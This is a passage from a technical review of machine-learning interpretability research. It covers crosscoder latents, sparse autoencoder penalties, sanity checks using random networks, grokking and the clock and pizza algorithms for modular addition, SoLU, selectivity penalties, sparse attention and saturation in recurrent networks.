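The chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder are easy to connect with chat training. Some activated on stereotypes, requests for harmful instructions, or a refusal the model had just given. Others activated on false statements by the user, questions about the model's feelings, requests for a summary, or questions that required information the model did not have. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

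Steering gave some evidence that the model uses these features. When Minder and colleagues added the direction for harmful requests while the model processed a question about making cheese, it first declined to give instructions, citing safety among other reasons, and then gave some general information. Steering with a latent for stereotypes produced a different refusal, which warned against generalising about groups of people.

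A crosscoder still cannot show whether chat training created a feature or only changed when an existing one is active. The L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mostly in different contexts. The two models may therefore share some concepts but use them in different contexts, which is still a real difference between the models.

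### The same information in fewer latents

In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) added penalties to top-k autoencoders, which normally have none. They trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents and a k of 32, 64 or 128 on the outputs of three image models.

One penalty is an L1 penalty on the latents that the top-k step discards, which could otherwise take any value up to the cut-off. The other is the ratio of the latents' L1 norm to the square root of their summed squares, computed before the top-k step. Four latents with a value of 1 have a ratio of 4/2 = 2, and a single latent with a value of 2 has a ratio of 1. The ratio does not change if all the values double, so this penalty favours fewer effective latents without shrinking the total. Both penalties apply only to latents that the top-k step selects for at least one image in the current batch. Without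 that restriction, many latents stopped activating.

Neither penalty noticeably harmed reconstruction. For the image model CLIP, with k = 64, the autoencoder explained 82.4% of the variance without a penalty, 82.4% with the L1 penalty on discarded latents and 82.6% with the ratio penalty.

Jacquier and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to recognise 1,000 kinds of image from only the largest latents. Given enough latents, the classifiers for all three autoencoders reached an accuracy of about 82%, but they needed far fewer latents when the autoencoder was trained with the ratio penalty. Averaged over classifiers given 1 to 32 latents, accuracy was 73% with that penalty and 60% without it. The L1 penalty on discarded latents made little difference.

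The ratio penalty thus concentrated the information about image classes without changing the total that a linear classifier could use. The number of latents needed to recognise a breed of dog would differ between these autoencoders even though the image model was the same, so that number partly reflects the penalty.

Both penalties also made the latents easier to interpret, as measured by how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. This score rose in nearly every test. In one of the largest changes, it went from 0.19 to 0.29 with the L1 penalty on discarded latents and to 0.27 with the ratio penalty. Jacquier and colleagues chose λ to maximise this score without harming reconstruction, so some improvement was to be expected. But the score improved over a wide range of λ, and latents trained with the penalties also did better on a check that used image labels.

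If the image model's own feature is broad, a penalty that makes the latent narrower would raise the score but make the latent a less accurate description of that feature. Jacquier and colleagues followed one latent from the same starting weights in two training runs, with and without the L1 penalty on discarded latents. The latent represented the same concept in both runs, but it was activated by a different range of images, and its score was 0.87 with the penalty and 0.53 without.

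### Readable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, removed the learned computation instead. They trained top-k autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions had new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and others had the weights the models started with before training.

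They scored each autoencoder automatically. A language model reads text that activates a latent and writes an explanation. It then reads new passages with some tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. If it does this well, the explanation has captured something about when the latent is active.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The method can produce low scores, though. When Heap and colleagues ran the trained model with a new random vector in place of each token every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

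The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which the scores clearly separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones. In a study on chess, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. But the scores overlap in large language models, which are the models people most want to interpret.

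A different measurement did distinguish trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent active on just one token has an entropy of zero, and one equally active on eight has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy increased in later layers of the trained models, which fits the idea that those layers represent more abstract properties. It stayed low in all layers of the random models.

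A latent from an untrained network was active on "papers", whether these were abrasive papers, a student's papers or a vehicle's papers. Another, from a network with random weights, was active on "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark. Such latents are easy to predict, but they respond to a string of letters regardless of its meaning. Only the trained models also had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had good explanations.

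Agreement between runs is also better evidence that something was learned than a good explanation is. In GPT-2, most of that agreement disappeared when the weights were random.

### Structure that comes from the data

Heap and colleagues point out that a random network may pass on structure from its input, so we can't conclude that the autoencoders created the features they found in random networks.

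Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of a few active features and the columns of D are the features' directions. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same features are active with the same strengths. An autoencoder that recovers z from the layer's output describes that output correctly, even though the layer has learned nothing. In the random language models, each token still had its own fixed vector, so a latent for "papers" could also describe the models' activations accurately.

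Real layers do more than multiply matrices, so Heap and colleagues also tested small random networks with ReLU units. These networks seemed to add some apparent sparsity of their own. A few active latents could describe their outputs for plain random noise almost as easily as their outputs for data built from sparse features. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving structure or adding it matters more in the random language models.

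Either way, when a latent in a trained model has a good explanation, it might reflect the text, what the model learned, or both, and the score alone can't show which.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Another control leaves the language model unchanged and randomizes part of the autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tried this on Gemma 2 2B, using autoencoders with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time. In one version, the directions that the latents write stayed fixed at random values. In another, training could change these directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A third version fixed the encoder's directions at random values, so training could adjust only the thresholds and what each latent writes.

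The table gives the results for BatchTopK autoencoders. The classification column shows how accurately the best single latent recognises a property such as the language of a text. The editing score measures whether swapping latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Classification | Editing |
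|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Written directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Written directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic explanations scored 0.88 for the autoencoder kept near its random start and 0.90 for the fully trained one. *Sanity Checks* concludes that the usual scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

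That conclusion seems right, but the versions are less random than their names suggest. When only the directions that latents write are fixed, training still determines when each latent is active, which is what the explanation score depends on. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents had an explanation score above 0.7.

The limit of 0.8 also lets a latent learn a substantial part of a real feature. A latent that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A stricter limit of 0.95 lowers the reachable cosine to about 0.31, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, so this learning probably doesn't explain the whole result.

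The scoring is part of the problem. The classification test picks the best of tens of thousands of latents, and one of them is likely to match a given property fairly well by chance. In a later layer of the same model, every BatchTopK version had an editing score between 0.49 and 0.51, so the editing test could hardly distinguish them. Reconstruction quality separated the fully trained autoencoders from the partly random ones in all 30 comparisons, but the synthetic tests showed that good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features.

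Results can differ on a harder task. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used latents to match symbols, including ones from libraries of formal mathematics, and gave more weight to latents that are rarely active. Its control was a random encoder with the same number of latents (131,072) and nearly the same average number active (123 compared with 128). The criterion, set before the test, was that the trained latents do significantly better than the random ones on at least 12 of 16 measurements. They met it, so sparsity with extra weight for rare latents was not enough on its own to match the trained encoder's performance.

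The random encoder matched the trained one imperfectly, which may have put it at some disadvantage. Its median number of active latents was only 50, and 11% of its latents were never active in the sample used to set its threshold. Still, matching symbols probably depends on many latents at once, so a single latent among thousands that happened to be useful would help much less than in the classification test.

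## Training with and without pressure on activations and attention

The experiments in this section compare networks trained with and without pressure on their activations or attention, using the same data and usually the same architecture. Networks can also differ because they start from different random weights, and few of the experiments measured how large those differences are. Modular addition is a useful first case because it is one of the few tasks for which researchers have worked out nearly the whole algorithm that a trained network uses.

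### An algorithm that can be read in full

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113. Modular addition wraps around like a clock, where 10 o'clock plus three hours is 1 o'clock. The networks were trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest.

The trained network places each number on several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, each step from one number to the next is a rotation by k/113 of a full turn, so the number a has the angle wa, with w = 2πk/113. The network combines the angles of a and b using identities such as

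cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right answer. On a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 instead of 1 with frequency 14, but −0.990 with frequency 35. Adding the scores from several circles therefore singles out the right answer.

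The main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing these from its outputs reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the other frequencies instead slightly improved its performance. Four more networks, trained in the same way from different starting weights, used the same algorithm with other frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Comparing frequencies would therefore show a difference between any two of these networks, even though they all had the same training settings and used the same algorithm.

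### How weight decay selects the solution

Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and works much like a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Developers routinely use it, mostly to improve performance on new data rather than to make networks interpretable. In this experiment, weight decay determined which solution the network reached.

The network memorised the training pairs in about 1,400 passes through the data. It did badly on unseen pairs until about 10,000 passes, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is called grokking. The circular algorithm had been forming gradually since the end of memorisation, and accuracy jumped as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay, the network only memorised and showed no sign of the circular algorithm.

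*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that weight decay strengthens the general circuit at the expense of the memorising one because, with enough data, the general circuit needs smaller weights to produce the same outputs. Memorising each additional pair takes more weight, whereas a general rule works for any number of pairs. The results Nanda and colleagues got when they varied the task fit this explanation. With modulus 53, there are only 2,809 pairs to memorise, and the networks never generalised at the original level of weight decay but did at five times that level. With modulus 113, networks that saw at least 60% of the pairs generalised immediately. *Omnigrok* (2022) also found that networks with less weight decay spend longer memorising before they generalise.

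Nanda and colleagues then replaced weight decay with an L1 penalty. They tried three strengths, with three runs each, and none of the networks generalised. With dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, all three runs generalised at two of the three rates they tried. Those networks used five to nine frequencies, compared with three to five for the networks described above.

They speculate that the L1 penalty discourages the circular algorithm because the algorithm needs to spread its computation across many neurons. The algorithm is sparse in frequencies but not in neurons. A penalty weaker than 1, the lowest strength they tried, might have allowed the network to learn it. Still, the result counts somewhat against the idea that sparsity pressure leads to interpretable algorithms, because here it may have prevented one.

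### The clock, the pizza and the choice of baseline

A network that generalises perfectly may not use this algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found that they learned at least two methods. The one described above, which they call the clock, requires multiplying values that depend on a by values that depend on b, which attention can do.

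The pizza algorithm instead averages the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can work out the answer from the line that the midpoint is on. This requires only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The score for an answer c is then

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The left-hand factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. The networks compensate by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite.

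The same factor distinguishes the algorithms, because only the pizza algorithm's score for the right answer depends on a − b. When Zhong and colleagues isolated three circles in turn in one network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the outputs each time, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks that varied in width and in how far attention could depend on the input. Networks with mostly learned attention used the clock algorithm, and those with mostly constant attention used the pizza algorithm. The change was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed more learned attention before they used the clock. All of these networks had 100% accuracy on unseen pairs. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which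 the researchers left for later work.

None of these networks had a penalty meant to make it interpretable, yet width and attention, which every designer has to choose, were enough to change the algorithm. No training setup is neutral, because even the "unpenalised" network in a paired experiment has a particular width and activation function, and usually some weight decay, all of which favour some solutions over others. Saying that a penalty distorts a computation can therefore only mean that it changes it relative to a stated baseline. For most purposes the sensible baseline is the kind of network people actually use, though its algorithm is not the "true" one for the task either.

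Whether two networks count as different also depends on how abstractly one describes them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Each group of neurons favours a set of evenly spaced answers, and the right answer is the only one that all the groups favour. In one pizza network, for example, the neurons with frequency 15 respond to numbers about 4 apart.

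This abstract description is useful but leaves out differences that can matter. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to one circle, the network got every sum wrong for certain values of a − b. A clock network reduced in the same way did not have this problem. Predicting how a damaged network would fail would therefore require knowing which algorithm it used.

### The displacement argument

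Nobody can check the effect of a penalty this thoroughly in a language model, but there is a general reason to expect such penalties to work poorly. A network that performs well has to capture the structure of its data. A researcher who adds a penalty is guessing what form that structure takes, such as one concept per neuron, usually with little evidence for the details. If the guess is wrong, the network can satisfy the penalty by giving up some performance or by moving the structure somewhere the penalty does not measure. A penalty leaves the network about as hard to interpret as before if it is weak and damages the network if it is strong.

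Under this argument, a penalty can still match the real structure, through luck or good information, and it should then make learning easier, as weight decay did for modular addition. The same networks failed to generalise with an L1 penalty, so that penalty looks like a wrong guess about the structure.

Some researchers who train sparse networks reply that a guess can be useful without being exactly right. Sparse autoencoders assume little more than that few features are active at once, yet their latents seem closer to the real features than neurons are. Researchers can add further constraints and see whether the results improve. The critics doubt that this will get very far. They argue that when an attempt fails, researchers learn that the guess was wrong but get few clues about which of its many details to change.

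Part of the displacement argument is hard to refute, because even when a penalty seems to have no drawbacks, a critic can always suspect that the complexity has moved somewhere nobody has looked. The most useful experiments therefore check a specific place where the complexity is likely to have moved.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, found such a hiding place in their own design. They wanted each neuron in a language model to represent a single feature. They did not add a penalty, but replaced the usual activation function with one that makes neurons compete:

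SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger values. Each value is then multiplied by its share. A strong value on a single neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), stays roughly the same, while a pattern spread over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This pushes training toward putting a feature on its own neuron.

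In early experiments the neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added layer normalisation after the SoLU, subtracting the mean of the layer's values and dividing by their standard deviation. With this change, SoLU models of every size up to about 50 billion parameters performed as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size.

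To compare interpretability, three of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

| Models | Ordinary: rated interpretable | SoLU: rated interpretable |
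|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers (four sizes) | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

For the four smaller sizes together, the difference is much too large to be chance. For the largest model, it is about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Part of the improvement came from the extra normalisation, since a 16-layer model that had this normalisation but not SoLU scored about halfway between the other two.

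The normalisation can also cause features to be missed, because it can undo the SoLU's suppression. For example, the SoLU turns the spread-out pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) into about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), which looks like weak activity on two neurons. The normalisation, leaving aside its learned scale and offset, turns this back into exactly (1, −1, 1, −1). Elhage and colleagues interpreted the values before the normalisation, so they would see only the weak activity, while the later layers received the original pattern at full strength.

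The researchers looked for this effect in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially before parts of the body. One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, examples that did not fit were much more common after the normalisation than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the difference was striking. The models' performance also improved once spread-out features could get through, which also suggests the effect is real.

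SoLU had both effects that the displacement argument predicts. Without the normalisation, it reduced performance, and with the normalisation, some features apparently became hidden. But the researchers also learned things they had not managed to learn from ordinary models, especially about the early layers. For example, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. On balance they considered SoLU an improvement, but they warned that someone who looked only at its activations could wrongly believe they had seen all the features.

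They later became more pessimistic about the ratings. A neuron may respond to one thing when it is strongly active and to many things when it is weakly active, and a design that favours large activations can improve the ratings without changing the weaker responses. Each rating also covers only one neuron, so the ratings cannot show whether a SoLU model and an ordinary model compute their answers in the same way.

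### Rewarding and penalising class selectivity

Image networks often have neurons that respond mainly to one class of image, such as dogs, and researchers have long used these neurons to explain what a network does. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested whether networks need them. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

(m − r) / (m + r)

where m is its average activation for the class it responds to most and r is its average for the other classes. The result is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They added the network's average selectivity to the training loss, as a penalty in some networks and a reward in others, and trained 20 networks at each strength.

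A moderate penalty on selectivity improved the accuracy of ResNet18, a standard image network, on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Networks trained without the penalty had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. The moderate penalty lowered selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12, about a third of its value without the penalty, and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. In a smaller network trained on a different dataset, the penalty could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, but it did not improve accuracy.

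Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the lowest strength tested, and at the highest it reduced ResNet18's accuracy to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos found that most units were still active on at least 80% of images at a strength that already did clear damage, so the reward had not simply made the units inactive on most images. Pressure towards units that are easy to label therefore harmed performance, as the displacement argument predicts for a form that does not suit the network.

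They also looked for displacement when they penalised selectivity. A network could avoid the penalty by spreading a "dog" signal over many units, so that no single unit is selective but a weighted sum of them is. They searched for the most selective weighted sums and found that these also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers. There, the most selective sums stayed about as selective at every penalty strength, so some of the signal may have moved from single units to combinations of units.

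As a second check, they compared whole layers, using a distance measure that doesn't depend on how signals are mixed among units. At nearly every penalty strength, penalised networks were further from unpenalised ones than from each other. This does much to separate the penalty's effect from that of the random starting weights. The comparison would be more convincing if it included the distances between pairs of unpenalised networks. If unpenalised networks vary more among themselves than penalised ones do, that alone could explain some of the gap.

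This is good evidence that a penalty can substantially change a network's internal representations without changing its accuracy. It is weaker evidence about whether the network's algorithm changes, because neither selectivity nor distance measures how a network gets from an image to an answer.

### Sparse attention in text classifiers

Attention weights show how strongly a model draws on each position in a text, so they seem to explain its output. Ordinary attention gives every position some weight, while sparse versions set many weights to exactly zero, which seems to leave a short list of the words that mattered.

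Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested this on two sets of reviews classified as positive or negative and one set of messages classified by topic. They point out that attention usually acts on internal vectors, not on the words themselves. The vector at the position of "dreadful" may also contain information about much of the sentence by the time attention acts on it.

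The researchers measured how evenly the words of a text influenced each internal vector, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (every word has the same influence). Depending on the model and dataset, the average was between 0.48 and 0.93 with ordinary attention and between 0.46 and 0.91 with sparse attention. The vectors were thus almost as mixed with sparse attention as with ordinary attention, so the few positions that sparse attention selected still carried information from many words.

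Meister and colleagues also compared the attention weights on film reviews with estimates of how much each word influenced the answer. The sparser the attention, the less the two agreed. They suggest that sparse attention may lead the model to spread information over other internal vectors, which would be the predicted kind of displacement, but they did not test this directly. The estimates of influence are also uncertain, since they come mostly from how the output responds to small changes in the input.

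They conclude that sparser attention spreads influence over more words, but the correlations they report are negative, which would mean that sparser attention concentrates influence on fewer words. Because this result is unclear, the case against sparse attention rests mainly on the mixed vectors and the declining agreement.

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, reached a more favourable conclusion, and Meister and colleagues acknowledge that sparse attention helped to explain the model's decisions in that work. The two findings may be compatible, because Treviso and Martins treat an explanation as a message about the decision. The words "dreadful" and "boring" can be enough for someone to guess that a model called a review negative, even if the model also relied on forty other words. Sparse attention could therefore produce short, informative messages and still be a poor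 guide to what influenced the model.

### Pressure that is present only during training

Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, trained small language models on simple children's stories. During training, each model processed every text twice, once normally and once with learned gates that kept only the k most relevant units and switched off the rest. The loss was the sum of the two errors. The "local" design selected units separately in each layer, while the "global" design selected the units for all layers after a preliminary pass through the text. After training they removed the gates, which left a standard transformer.

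They compared these models with an ordinary one on several measures. One was the number of connections in the circuit that works out who receives something in a sentence, as found by an automatic method. Another was the average number of active latents in a sparse autoencoder trained on the model. A third was perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Connections in circuit | Active latents | Perplexity |
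|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79 | 7.2 | 5.73 |
| Local, k = 8 | 36 | 5.0 | 6.47 |
| Local, k = 4 | 30 | 4.0 | 6.58 |
| Local, k = 2 | 54 | 4.9 | 6.55 |
| Local, k = 1 | 36 | 5.3 | 6.58 |
| Global, k = 8 | 70 | 5.2 | 6.97 |
| Global, k = 4 | 41 | 4.9 | 6.73 |
| Global, k = 2 | 30 | 4.6 | 6.66 |
| Global, k = 1 | 38 | 5.5 | 6.49 |

Every constrained model had a smaller circuit and fewer active latents than the ordinary one, and the autoencoders preserved more of the constrained models' behaviour. Ferrao and colleagues tested the neurons of only one constrained model with automatic explanations, and their average score was 0.46, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary model. But the constrained models had 13% to 22% higher perplexity than the ordinary model.

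Circuit size does not change steadily with the strength of the constraint, though. Among the local models, the circuit shrank from 36 connections to 30 as k fell from 8 to 4, then grew to 54 at k = 2. Each setting has only one figure, so it is hard to know how much of this variation is due to the random starting weights. The constrained models may also have smaller circuits partly because they are worse at the task. The automatic method used the same cut-off for every model, and a connection is less likely to reach it in a model that hardly performs the behaviour.

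Ferrao and colleagues were surprised to find that overall sparsity fell even though interpretability seemed to improve. They measured sparsity with an L1 norm, which rose from 0.44 in the ordinary model to between 0.62 and 0.76 in the others. They describe it as a norm of the weights in one place and of the activations in another. Either way, an L1 norm can rise just because the nonzero values get larger, so the increase does not show that more weights or units were in use. Their finding that specialised units can exist without overall sparsity is plausible, but a count of nonzero or nearly zero values would be better evidence for it.

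### Training a network together with its autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is normally trained on a finished network and cannot change it. In a small experiment, researchers instead trained several autoencoders together with a four-layer language model that predicted Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. The model's loss included the autoencoders' reconstruction errors and sparsity penalties, so training also changed the model's weights to make its activations easier to reconstruct from a few latents.

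A model can reduce the reconstruction error simply by making all its activations smaller, because smaller activations produce smaller errors. To prevent this, the experimenter divided each error by the size of the activations.

After training, the experimenter discarded the autoencoders and trained new ones on the jointly trained model and on an ordinary one, doing this for ten pairs of models. With about 50 active latents, the new autoencoders preserved the jointly trained models' predictions better than the ordinary models' in most layers, although the benefit was unreliable in one of those layers. The jointly trained models also predicted the text slightly better, possibly because the extra loss reduced overfitting, which is a serious problem with so little text.

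This result appears to be a counterexample to the displacement argument, because the pressure did no visible harm. But the only evidence that the model became more interpretable comes from sparse autoencoders, which the training optimised for. If "red" and "fruit" often occur together, the model could reduce the extra loss by storing them as one direction, and a new autoencoder would then describe that direction accurately with a single latent. Both scores would improve, although the model would have lost a distinction that an ordinary model keeps. The experimenter saw no sign of this merging in the latents, but did not test for it systematically. A direct test would be to train both models on data with known features and check, without using an autoencoder, whether each model can still distinguish "red" from "fruit".

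## Penalties that push units to an on or off state

A sparsity penalty pushes a network's values towards zero, while a saturation penalty pushes each unit to a point where its output no longer responds to small changes in its input. For many activation functions, the unit can be either fully on or fully off at that point. There is far less evidence on saturation penalties than on sparsity penalties. Most of it comes from small networks on simple tasks, and hardly any of it compares the algorithms that the same network learns with and without the penalty.

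### When saturation and sparsity agree

Goroshin and LeCun's penalty is the distance from a unit's input, z, to the nearest flat part of its activation function. For ReLU units, this equals the L1 penalty on activations, so encouraging saturation is the same as encouraging sparsity, and the penalty shrinks activations as L1 usually does.

A hard tanh outputs −1 for inputs below −1, 1 for inputs above 1, and the input itself in between. The penalty is the input's distance from the nearest flat part of this function, which is 1 − |z| for an input z between −1 and 1. It is 0.7 at an input of 0.3 and 0.6 at 0.4, so it pushes these inputs towards 1, and it pushes an input of −0.3 towards −1. The penalty is largest at an input of zero, where an L1 penalty would be zero.

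Suppose the best output for the task from such a unit is a, and the loss for an output h is (a − h)² + λ(1 − |h|). For a positive a, the loss is smallest at h = a + λ/2, or at h = 1 if that sum is larger than 1. With a = 0.3 and λ = 0.4, the unit outputs 0.5, while an L1 penalty of the same strength would give 0.1. If a is zero, outputs of λ/2 and −λ/2 are equally good, so the sign depends on something arbitrary, such as the starting weights.

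With an activation function that is flat at 0 and at 1, both penalties push units towards being fully off, but only the saturation penalty also pushes them towards being fully on.

### Different activation functions, different features

Goroshin and LeCun trained autoencoders on images and looked at what each unit had learned. ReLU units trained with the penalty learned edges from patches of natural images, and strokes and other parts of digits from handwriting. Hard tanh units trained without the penalty each copied a small group of neighbouring pixels. Adding the penalty to these units made no difference on black-and-white digits, because a copied pixel was already fully on or off, but it produced a more varied set of features on natural images.

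The penalty's strength also affected what units learned. Goroshin and LeCun raised it gradually while training on small colour photographs and followed individual hard tanh units. Between strengths of 0.1 and 0.5, one unit changed from a patch of pixels to a short edge. Between 0.5 and 1, another changed from an edge to a template of a horse. The photographs were the same throughout, so the data alone did not determine which feature a unit learned. However, the evidence is limited to pictures of a few units, with no measurement of how typical they are.

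An autoencoder can also nearly eliminate this penalty by multiplying its encoder weights by ten. Most inputs then land beyond −1 or 1, though each unit still responds to the same pattern. Goroshin and LeCun saw such rescaling in a two-dimensional example. In their hard tanh experiments on images, they made the encoder and decoder share weights so that scaling them up would harm the reconstruction.

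### From binary units to a list of states

Researchers who want to interpret a network value saturation mainly because it lets them list the network's possible states. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries its activations from each step to the next. If four of its units are always at −1 or 1 and the rest are constant, it has at most 16 states. A researcher can record which state each symbol leads to from each of these, and so write the network as a finite-state machine. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) describes the limiting case, in which all the weights grow without bound, tanh units become step functions and the network becomes "a discrete automaton-like device". *Seeking Interpretability and Explainability in Binary Activated Neural Networks* (2022) makes a similar case for threshold units, comparing them to the yes-or-no splits of a regression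 tree.

Researchers have extracted finite-state machines from ordinary recurrent networks since the 1990s. Critics object that this requires dividing a continuous range of activations into regions, and that the division may itself create the machine's states. The division is unnecessary when the units are already saturated at on or off.

In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) added random noise to each unit's input during training instead of using a saturation penalty. They trained networks with 20 tanh units on addition and on nine regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise. At an input of 0, the slope of tanh is 1, so noise of 0.1 shifts the output by about 0.1. At an input of 3, the slope is only about 0.01, so the same noise shifts the output by about 0.001.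 A unit that has to give a reliable output therefore moves towards −1 or 1.

They also put an L1 penalty on the weights, which pushes units towards zero, where noise does the most harm. To keep the noise from counteracting the penalty, they multiplied it by the unit's previous output, so that a unit at zero receives none. This produced both sparsity and saturation. In one network, four units were always close to −1 or 1 and the other 16 stayed near zero. A hard tanh saturation penalty would have pushed those 16 towards −1 or 1 as well.

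That network had learned a language called Tomita 3, which excludes any string with an odd run of b's after an odd run of a's. Its activations fell into eight tight clusters, and from any given cluster, the same symbol always led to the same next cluster. Oliva and Lago-Fernández treated the clusters as the states of a machine and merged the equivalent ones, which left the smallest machine that recognises Tomita 3, with five states. They report the same success on every problem.

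The clusters were also stable. When the researchers disturbed the activations, the network returned to the expected clusters within a few symbols. On two of the languages, the noisy networks kept 100% accuracy on strings of a million symbols, though they had trained on strings of at most 100 symbols. An LSTM, a more elaborate recurrent network, began to fail on Tomita 3 at around 300,000 symbols.

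### A description of the task, or of the network?

Merging combines states that no further input could distinguish. Any network that moves predictably among finitely many states and classifies every string correctly will therefore reduce to the same five-state machine, the smallest one for the language, whatever its training. That machine describes Tomita 3. The eight states before merging are more informative about this particular network, because another network could solve the task with nine or ninety.

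Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, give some reason to think the network would have formed such states without the noise. They trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units to report whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even. It first learned a separate state for every training sequence. States that called for the same future answers then merged until finitely many remained, and at that point the network became accurate on sequences far longer than any in training. In their theory, the merging needs neither noise nor a penalty. If two sequences need the same answers and the network already gets one right, moving the other's activations closer to it is a quick way to reduce the error.

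The final machine still had far more than the two states the task requires. Merging required enough training data and small enough starting weights; otherwise the network memorised its training sequences. So a finite-state machine can be a fair description of an unpenalised network, but the training conditions affect how many states the machine has and whether it forms at all.

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, found a different mismatch when they looked for a simple function to translate the states of trained recurrent networks into those of the smallest machine. The functions they found instead mapped the networks' states to "superstates", each of which grouped several of the machine's states.

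The missing experiment is to train the same network with and without noise, from several sets of starting weights, and compare the states before any merging. The LSTM comparison cannot replace it, because an LSTM differs in architecture as well as in noise.

### Recoding graded quantities

Regular languages are a favourable test for binary units because they require only a finite set of states. Many other quantities come in degrees, and representing them can take more binary units than graded ones. For example, one graded unit can represent eight levels of certainty with eight different activations, but this takes at least three binary units, since two have only four combinations.

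The recoding can change the algorithm too. A network with a graded unit can count by adding the same amount to it each time. A network that counts in binary has to carry, so going from three (011) to four (100) changes all three units. Someone who interpreted the saturated network might describe its carrying mechanism perfectly, even though a network trained without the penalty might not have one.

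Gao and colleagues took circuits from their trained weight-sparse transformers, gradually forced every unit in them to one of two values, and measured how much worse the circuits did. The circuits often still worked, but not always. One unit took three distinct values for different depths of bracket nesting. The values of other units grew steadily through the text, which helped the model attend to recent words. Both kinds of unit are easy to understand even though they aren't binary.

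In the same experiment, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but were generally harder to binarise, though the binarisation results were noisy.

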